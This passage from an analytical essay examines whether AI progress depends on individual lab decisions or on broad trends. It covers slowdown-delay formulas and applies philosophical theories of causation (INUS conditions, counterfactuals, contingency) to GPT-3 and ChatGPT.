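If the loops total less than 1, growth slows unless developers keep adding chips or people, while a total above 1 makes growth accelerate even without those additions. Cunningham and colleagues judge that the loops are not yet strong enough to cause this acceleration. They also list bottlenecks that could weaken the effect of capability on research, including shortages of human labour and of compute for experiments and training.

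Feedback can magnify the effect of a decision even when the total elasticity is below 1. Suppose a laboratory, or a whole industry, permanently raises its research input by 10%. In the example, its methods eventually become 37% better than they would have been. Without the loop through capability, the total elasticity would be 0.3 and the gain would be only 15%. A model with strong feedback therefore doesn't necessarily favour the trend view, because small differences in early decisions can lead to large differences later unless rivals quickly copy the results.

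*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* also models AI systems that do research, but it deliberately leaves out the compute needed for experiments and training. Its author warns that the model therefore can't show when a shortage of that compute would prevent an explosion in software progress. The model also assumes that the developer always divides labour and compute to produce the most research. That assumption is reasonable for studying how fast AI could improve itself, but it excludes a developer that chooses to hold back.

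### An extra year or two

When Amodei called on the industry to slow down in September 2026, he claimed that a slowdown could buy "an extra year or two". Under the formula of Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, this is easy to reproduce. If a milestone is T years away at the current pace and growth falls to a fraction f of its old rate until somebody reaches it, then

delay = T · (1/f − 1).

If a milestone is two years away, cutting growth by a third delays it by one year, and cutting growth by half delays it by two. A temporary slowdown to half the usual pace would have to last two years to cause a one-year delay, or four years to cause a two-year delay. A complete stop would have to last as long as the delay itself, one or two years.

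The worked example gives a similar answer. Halving compute growth delayed a milestone three years away by 21 months with easy substitution and by 26 months with poor substitution. Amodei's estimate therefore doesn't depend on a particular view of σ. But in that example, compute would have to grow more slowly for nearly five years, a far larger commitment than the pauses of 2026.

A pause in research has much less effect if chips and staff keep accumulating. In the original example without a slowdown, suppose everyone stops improving algorithms for the whole first year while research compute and labour continue to grow fourfold. Methods then reach 8 times their starting efficiency only two months late, because the inputs of later years are much larger and soon make up for the missing work. The recovery would probably be slower than the equation predicts, since some experiments have to wait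 for the results of others. But the calculation suggests that an agreement to stop research for a year and keep buying chips would delay progress by much less than a year.

The estimated delay would also be harder to achieve if AI greatly sped up research. If AI systems can replace human researchers and don't need many more chips for experiments, much of the progress would continue despite a limit on compute. Faster progress also brings the milestone closer. If it is only six months away, growth has to fall to a third of its old rate to delay it by one year, and to a fifth to delay it by two.

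The estimate also assumes that almost everybody slows down. In 2026, open models were about four months behind the best closed ones. If their developers alone did not slow down, the slowdown would delay progress by a year only if losing the leaders' example and published ideas set them back another eight months. That is possible, since the news of GPT-3 may have sped up its rivals by 1 to 18 months, but it can't be counted on.

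Other advocates of a slowdown want much more time. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a July plan to spread the development of superintelligence over "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year. By the same formula, progress would have to fall to a tenth of its expected pace. A developer that secretly continued at full speed would make a year of the others' progress in about five weeks, so the plan depends on the agreement it proposes between the United States and China for a slowdown that each can verify.

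## How the answer changes with the kind of causal claim

The word "cause" covers several relations, so a laboratory can be a cause of a model in one sense but not in another. If one developer slows down and a rival carries on at full speed, the technology may still arrive on time. The first developer could still have been a cause of progress in another sense, for example if it had built most of the models that people used.

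### Necessary, sufficient and INUS conditions

A condition is necessary for an outcome if the outcome cannot occur without it, and sufficient if the outcome always occurs when the condition does. Most everyday causes are neither. Mackie (1965), in *Causes and Conditions*, imagines experts who conclude that a short circuit caused a house fire. The short circuit was not necessary, because an overturned oil stove could also have started a fire. It was not sufficient, because nothing would have burned without flammable material nearby, or if a sprinkler had been in the right place. But the short circuit, the flammable material and the lack of a sprinkler were sufficient together, and the other two would not have started a fire without the short circuit.

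Mackie calls such a cause an INUS condition: an "insufficient but necessary part of a condition which is itself unnecessary but sufficient". In symbols, A is an INUS condition of P if, for some X and Y,

P occurs if and only if (A and X) or Y,

where neither A nor X is sufficient alone. X is whatever else the short circuit needed, and Y covers all the other ways a fire could have started. A person can know that A is an INUS condition without being able to list everything in X and Y. This is fortunate for historians, who can rarely list either.

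Some INUS conditions are also necessary, because they belong to every set of conditions sufficient for the effect. Nobody catches yellow fever without the virus, but people who are immune don't get sick when exposed to it.

Mahoney, Kimball and Koivu (2009) distinguish five types of cause in *The Logic of Historical Explanation in the Social Sciences*. A cause can be necessary, sufficient, or both, or it can be an INUS condition or a SUIN condition. A SUIN condition is one of several ways to bring about something necessary. For example, a company must be able to afford the compute to train a large model, and either cheap chips or a generous investor could make it affordable. Affordable compute is then a necessary condition, and cheap chips and the investor are each SUIN conditions.

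"The Logic of Historical Explanation in the Social Sciences" proposes ranking causes by "sequence elaboration", which considers where a cause stands in a chain of events and what types of cause make up the rest of the chain. For example, suppose affordable compute was necessary for a model, but cheap chips were only one way to make compute affordable. It doesn't follow that cheap chips were necessary for the model.

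Mahoney and Barrenechea, in *The logic of counterfactual analysis in case-study explanation*, conclude that counterfactuals about necessary and SUIN conditions are the most useful. Without a necessary condition, the outcome would not have occurred. But a historian who imagines away an INUS condition cannot conclude anything about the outcome without establishing which alternatives were available.

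### Raising probabilities and pre-empting rivals

A looser definition avoids talk of guarantees. Little (2013), in *Causal concepts*, describes a social cause as something whose presence makes an outcome more likely:

probability of P given A > probability of P given not-A.

For an outcome that either happens or doesn't, Northcott's causal strength is the difference between the two probabilities, provided the background stays the same.

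The philosopher David Lewis based causation on counterfactual dependence, meaning that the effect would not have occurred without the cause. *Sensitive and Insensitive Causation* (Woodward 2006) gives a standard example. Suzy throws a rock and breaks a glass bottle. Nobody else is ready to throw, so the bottle would have survived without her. In another version, which philosophers call a case of pre-emption, a friend would have thrown a rock a second later if Suzy hadn't. Suzy still breaks the bottle, but it would have broken anyway.

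In a version Mackie discusses, Smith and Jones commit a crime, but the head of their organisation would have sent others if they had refused. Smith and Jones are still a cause under his definition, because they belonged to the only sufficient set of conditions that was complete that day. The set that included the substitutes required Smith and Jones to be absent. Lewis can reach the same conclusion by tracing a chain in which each step depends on the one before. Once the substitutes have gone home, the crime depends on what Smith and Jones do next, which depends on their earlier agreement to go.

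Lewis later added the idea of influence, in which the time and manner of an effect depend on the time and manner of its cause. If Suzy throws slightly later, the bottle breaks slightly later. OpenAI had this kind of influence on GPT-3. If it had started training three months later with different text, the model would have appeared later and behaved differently. This is a good reason to give OpenAI credit for GPT-3 even if a rival would soon have built something similar. But it is little help to a laboratory deciding whether its restraint would change anything, since that depends on what its rivals would do.

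### One model and two possible builders

A small example brings most of these ideas together. Let P(t) mean that a model of GPT-3's class exists by date t, and suppose that it depends on three conditions:

- H: a training run of that size is affordable.
- L: OpenAI commits to such a run in time.
- R(t): a rival would commit to one in time to finish by t, whatever OpenAI does.

Then

P(t) occurs if and only if H and (L or R(t)),

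which is the same as (H and L) or (H and R(t)). The definition of L says "commits" for a reason. If L meant that OpenAI had successfully trained the model, L would be sufficient by itself.

Affordable chips (H) belong to both sufficient sets, so they are necessary. They are not sufficient, because someone must also commit to training a model. The laboratory's decision (L) is an INUS condition, meaning an insufficient but necessary part of a set that is sufficient but not necessary. L is insufficient because it needs H, and its set is unnecessary because a rival's decision could replace L.

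Suppose R is false for June 2020 and true for the end of 2022. The assumption about June 2020 is reasonable because Cottier found no sign that anyone else had trained such a model while OpenAI kept GPT-3 secret. If H and L are both true, the causal strengths are as follows.

| | By June 2020 | By the end of 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Model exists | yes | yes |
| Model exists without OpenAI's commitment | no | yes |
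| Strength of L | 1 | 0 |
| Strength of H | 1 | 1 |

OpenAI's decision is therefore necessary in the circumstances of 2020, but it makes no difference to whether such a model exists at the end of 2022. The rival's causal strength at the later date is also 0, because OpenAI's commitment is enough without it. Each laboratory could truthfully claim that its own restraint would not have prevented the model, but if both had held back, there would have been no model.

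It is harder to find out when R became true, because GPT-3 had encouraged DeepMind to build Gopher. The logical formula doesn't show this influence. *Boolean Difference-Making*, by Baumgartner and Falk, develops a stricter successor to Mackie's theory that gives a causal reading only to formulas with no redundant parts. But *Reductive INUS theory* presents a case in which the regularities don't determine a unique causal structure even under this stricter theory. Historians need other evidence, such as dated plans, to learn whether one laboratory influenced another.

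### A rival who becomes more likely

In practice, nobody knows the date on which a rival would have succeeded. Let r(t) be the probability that one would have built the model by date t without OpenAI. If H and L are true, the model exists with probability 1. Without L, the probability is r(t), so

strength of L = 1 − r(t).

Suppose, for illustration, that a rival had an even chance of succeeding within 13 months of GPT-3's publication. If Cottier's estimate is right, that is about when DeepMind would have finished Gopher without the news of GPT-3. Suppose also that the chance of success was the same every month until somebody succeeded. The strength of L after t months is then 2^(−t/13).

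| Months after publication | Chance that a rival would have succeeded | Strength of L |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.00 |
| 6 | 27% | 0.73 |
| 13 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 24 | 72% | 0.28 |
| 36 | 85% | 0.15 |
| 60 | 96% | 0.04 |

Two people can agree on every number in the table and still reach different conclusions about OpenAI's importance if they ask about different dates. OpenAI was decisive for AI capabilities in the summer of 2020 but hardly mattered for those in 2025.

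A month adds to the delay only if no rival has succeeded yet, and the strength of L for that month is the probability that none has. The expected delay is therefore the sum of the strengths over all future months, which is 13/ln 2, or about 19 months. This average is longer than 13 months because the wait is very long in a few imagined histories. In reality, a rival's chance of succeeding would probably have risen as chips became cheaper, which would shorten the average.

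H keeps a strength of 1 throughout the table only because the comparison is with compute that never becomes affordable, which was hardly a realistic alternative. Suppose instead that chips had always cost twice as much. If performance per dollar grows by 49% a year, each level of it would have arrived about 21 months late. Even if no company had been willing to pay more, H would have had a strength of 1 for those 21 months and 0 afterwards. Compared with a realistic alternative, then, the strength of compute for a model of a given class also falls to 0 eventually.

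### Why a necessary cause can be a weak one

Some historians rank causes by necessity. Northcott cites the remark that if mosquitoes were as necessary to the fall of the Roman empire as the Christians were, neither was the more important cause. The philosopher Raymond Martin proposed a more refined rule. As Northcott reports it, A is a more important cause than B if two things are true:

- A was necessary for the outcome, or B was not.
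- Without B, events would have come closer to the actual outcome than they would have without A.

Under this rule, an unnecessary cause can never be more important than a necessary one. Northcott rejects the rule with a counterexample. A necessary cause might raise the probability of an outcome from 0 to 0.1, while an unnecessary one raises it from 0.1 to 0.9. The unnecessary cause is much stronger because it increases the probability by 0.8, compared with 0.1 for the necessary cause.

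Affordable compute could have been a weak necessary cause of this kind. Suppose a run of GPT-3's size became affordable in 2018, before anyone had decided to attempt one, and this raised the chance of such a model by June 2020 from 0 to 0.1. OpenAI's later decision might have raised the chance from 0.02, the chance that a rival would build one without OpenAI, to 0.9. Compute would then have a strength of 0.1 and the decision a strength of 0.88. Compute had a strength of 1 in the earlier example because that example took OpenAI's commitment as given, whereas in 2018 OpenAI had not yet committed.

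Northcott concedes that his counterexamples require some element of chance. If known conditions fully determine an outcome, a cause that was necessary in the circumstances has a strength of 1 and any other has a strength of 0, so Martin's ranking does no harm. But historians seldom know that much, and in 2018 nobody could have predicted GPT-3 with near certainty. Necessity is also a very weak requirement. Human greed may have been necessary for the Second World War, but it doesn't explain why that war occurred and not a slightly different one. Similarly, electricity was necessary for GPT-3 but does little to explain it.

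García-Montoya and Mahoney (2019), in *The Logic of Critical Event Analysis*, give equal weight to necessity and sufficiency. They estimate each as a percentage of possible cases. An important cause must score well above 50% on at least one of the two and well above 0% on both, which excludes trivial conditions. In the example, OpenAI's decision is about 98% necessary and 90% sufficient for a model by June 2020, so it easily qualifies. For a model by 2025, it is only about 4% necessary under the assumptions of the table above, which is too close to 0% to qualify. Affordable compute is fully necessary, but it was only 10% sufficient in 2018, so it barely qualifies for the 2020 outcome. The percentages are invented, but moderate changes to them would not alter the ranking.

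### Underlying and proximate causes

Defenders of the trend view might answer that compute was still the more important cause, because cheap chips were part of why OpenAI decided to train GPT-3. The historian A. H. M. Jones argued similarly that barbarian invasions were more important to the fall of Rome than internal decay, since the invasions had caused some of the decay.

Northcott replies that an earlier cause in a chain isn't necessarily stronger than a later one. He compares two possible causes of a major terrorist attack on the United States in the early 2000s. One is American funding that, he assumes, helped Osama bin Laden's network in the 1980s. The other is the cell that Mohamed Atta formed in Germany. He supposes that each raised the probability of an attack from 0.1 to 0.7. The two causes would then be equally strong, even if the funding eventually led to the cell. The order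 of events affects only which conditions count as background for each cause.

When two causes seem equally important, which one matters more can depend on the outcome's date. Atta's cell probably explains why there was an attack in 2001 rather than 2002, but not why there was one in 2001 rather than after 2020, since a network that strong would have found another cell by then. Northcott gives a similar political example, in which a richer middle class demands political rights and wins democratic reform. Without the demand, there would be no reform in the short run, but growing wealth would eventually create the demand again, so wealth is the more important cause in the long run. Confidence in very large language models may have played a similar role to the middle class's demand. If OpenAI had lost that confidence in 2019, GPT-3 would have come later, but falling chip prices would have kept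 making the experiment more attractive to others.

Underlying causes also tend to answer a different question from proximate ones. Northcott imagines a government with 30 possible policies. Investors can threaten to withdraw their money, which rules out the five radical ones, and a minister picks one of the other 25. The threat explains why the policy isn't radical, while the minister's choice explains why the government adopted that particular conventional policy. Chip prices likewise ruled out a model of GPT-3's size in 2010, but by 2020 they allowed many projects, from game-playing programs to models of proteins, so they don't explain why OpenAI spent the money on a language model.

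Mackie makes a related point about what he calls the causal field, the range of cases within which one looks for a difference. If a man exposed to radiation develops skin cancer, the radiation may explain why he has it now and didn't before. But it can't explain why he developed it and other exposed men didn't, because they were all exposed.

Economists who compare 2020 with 2010 can therefore name compute as the cause, but historians who compare OpenAI with Google in 2020 need another explanation, because both companies could afford the training run.

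### Causes that depend on everything else

Causal claims also differ in how easily a change of circumstances would make them false. Lewis gave the example of writing a strong reference that wins someone a job. The rejected candidate works elsewhere, and as a result several people meet different partners and have different children, who eventually die. Those deaths depend on the letter, but any of many small changes would have broken the connection, so Lewis called it sensitive. He called the connection between a point-blank shot and the death it causes insensitive, because only something remarkable would prevent that death.

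Woodward distinguishes two conditionals. The first is that if the cause occurs, so does the effect, and the second is that if the cause doesn't occur, neither does the effect. He argues that people's causal judgements depend mostly on how robust the first is. If Suzy throws a rock at a bottle, the bottle will break in a wide range of weather and from many angles. If she scratches her nose, the bottle will break only if, say, Billy has promised to throw a rock when she does. The bottle's breaking can depend on what Suzy does in both cases, but people find it strange to say that she broke it by scratching her nose.

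By this standard, "more training compute improves a language model's predictions" is a fairly insensitive claim, since it has held for many developers, designs and collections of text. "Releasing a chatbot starts an investment boom" is very sensitive, since two other companies had released chatbots a few months before ChatGPT without starting one. The boom required a good enough model, a free website and an enthusiastic public. This sensitivity has little to do with the length of the causal chain, since only two months separated ChatGPT's release from Microsoft's announcement that it would invest billions more in OpenAI.

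The description of the effect matters too. Woodward notes that a throw's connection to a broken bottle is less sensitive than its connection to one exact pattern of fragments. Similarly, OpenAI's commitment in 2019 would have led to some model of GPT-3's class under many circumstances, but even a small change in the training data would have given the model slightly different strengths and weaknesses. Trend accounts mostly explain coarse outcomes and laboratory histories explain fine ones, which is partly why trends look so robust.

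A laboratory considering holding back needs the other conditional, about what would happen without the cause. An example is "If OpenAI had not trained GPT-3, there would have been no such model by the end of 2020." This could have become false if one manager at Google had approved one more project. Woodward gives such conditionals less weight because he is describing how people judge causes, not how they should choose policies. He also accepts that people may disagree about which changes are too far-fetched to consider, and suggests naming a particular change and asking whether the claim would still hold. For GPT-3, the useful change to name is a rival starting six months earlier.

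### Contingency and inevitability

*Historicity and explanation* (Ereshefsky and Turner, 2019) describes two senses of contingency distinguished by the philosopher John Beatty. An event is contingent upon an earlier event if it causally depends on that earlier event. It is contingent per se if it might not have happened, or might have happened differently. Eric Desjardins adds probabilities. If an outcome requires two steps, each with a probability of 0.5, its probability is 0.25. If the probability of the first step falls to 0.2, the probability of the outcome falls to 0.1.

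People who call advanced AI inevitable deny that its arrival is contingent per se. They don't deny that it is contingent upon earlier events. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil even insist that each technology depends on the ones before it. Nor do they have to believe that any particular decision was bound to happen. Suppose OpenAI had a 0.7 chance of committing to GPT-3, and that if it hadn't, a rival would have built such a model by some date with probability r. The chance of a model by that date is

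0.7 + 0.3 · r.

The probability that the model exists is 0.73 for an early date with r = 0.1 and 0.97 for a later date with r = 0.9. The model is almost certain to exist by the later date, even though OpenAI could easily have decided otherwise. Someone who believes in inevitability has to deny only that the later outcome depends much on any single decision.

The philosopher Kim Sterelny calls explanations of this type "robust process explanations". According to Ereshefsky and Turner, they cover outcomes that result from whole populations and their institutions, whatever specific individuals decide. One example is Peter Turchin's theory that all empires go through cycles of chronic instability.

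For AI, such an explanation requires several developers who could replace one another and whose decisions don't all go wrong for the same reason. If three rivals each have an independent 50% chance of building a model by some date, the chance that all three fail is 0.5³, or 12.5%. But if all three are waiting for somebody to show that very large models are useful, the chance that they all fail could be close to 50%. DeepMind and Google both seem to have doubted the usefulness of very large models before GPT-3. The claim that the next year or two of progress was inevitable was therefore weaker in 2019 than it is now that the doubt has gone.

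Beatty connects contingency with the idea that the laws of nature leave the future open. Ereshefsky and Turner object that historians don't need to settle this, because what matters is how little anyone knows in advance. García-Montoya and Mahoney similarly define a contingent event as one that was unexpected, given a stated set of expectations. Based on average growth in training compute, a model of GPT-3's size would have been expected about 25 months after OpenAI published GPT-3. By García-Montoya and Mahoney's definition, such a model was contingent in 2020 but would not have been by the second half of 2022.

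A "critical event" here is one that is both contingent and causally important. OpenAI's decision to train GPT-3 is one if the outcome being explained is the existence of such a model by June 2020. Affordable compute isn't, because people had expected for decades that chips would become cheaper. If the outcome is such a model by a later date, a gradual explanation fits better, in which many small improvements and purchases push in the same direction and none is critical.

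### Four causes compared

How a real cause is classified depends on whether a substitute was available. *The Logic of Process Tracing Tests in the Social Sciences* (Mahoney 2012) describes two tests for judging the evidence for such a claim. A hypothesis must pass a "hoop test" to survive, but passing lends it much support only if the test is hard to pass. Passing a "smoking gun test" confirms a hypothesis, but failing one doesn't necessarily count much against it, especially if the evidence would rarely turn up even if the hypothesis were true.

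The hypothesis that Google or DeepMind was about to build its own GPT-3 passes a hoop test, since both had the chips, data and engineers. But this is weak support, because they had had these for some time without building one. An approved plan for such a run from before May 2020 would be a smoking gun. None has become public, but companies seldom publish such plans, so its absence is also only weak evidence against the hypothesis. The ChatGPT case is much clearer. OpenAI had already trained GPT-4 and intended to release it in early 2023, which is close to a smoking gun that an alternative was ready.

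The table applies each form of causal claim to four causes. For the first three, the outcome is a model of GPT-3's class by June 2020. For the fourth, ChatGPT, it is an investment boom under way by January 2023. If a cause was necessary for the outcome by a given date, no alternative would have produced it by then, so the entries on pre-emption refer to later dates.

| | Affordable compute | The transformer | OpenAI's GPT-3 run | The ChatGPT release |
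|---|---|---|---|---|
| Necessary for the stated date | Yes | Probably | Probably | Probably |
| Necessary three years later | Yes, if the alternative is that it never came | Probably not | Probably not | No |
| Sufficient alone | No | No | No | No |
| INUS condition | Yes, and part of every sufficient set | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Raised the probability | Yes, by an amount that depends on the price imagined instead | Yes | Greatly for 2020, less for each later year | Greatly for January 2023, little for the end of that year |
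| Pre-empted an alternative | No | Probably, since other groups had parallel designs | Probably, though no rival run is known to have been under way | Yes, the planned release of GPT-4 |
| Where the evidence runs out | How much more OpenAI would have paid | How many groups were close in 2017, and how well their designs would have scaled | What rivals privately planned in 2019 and 2020 | Whether GPT-4 would have caused the same excitement |
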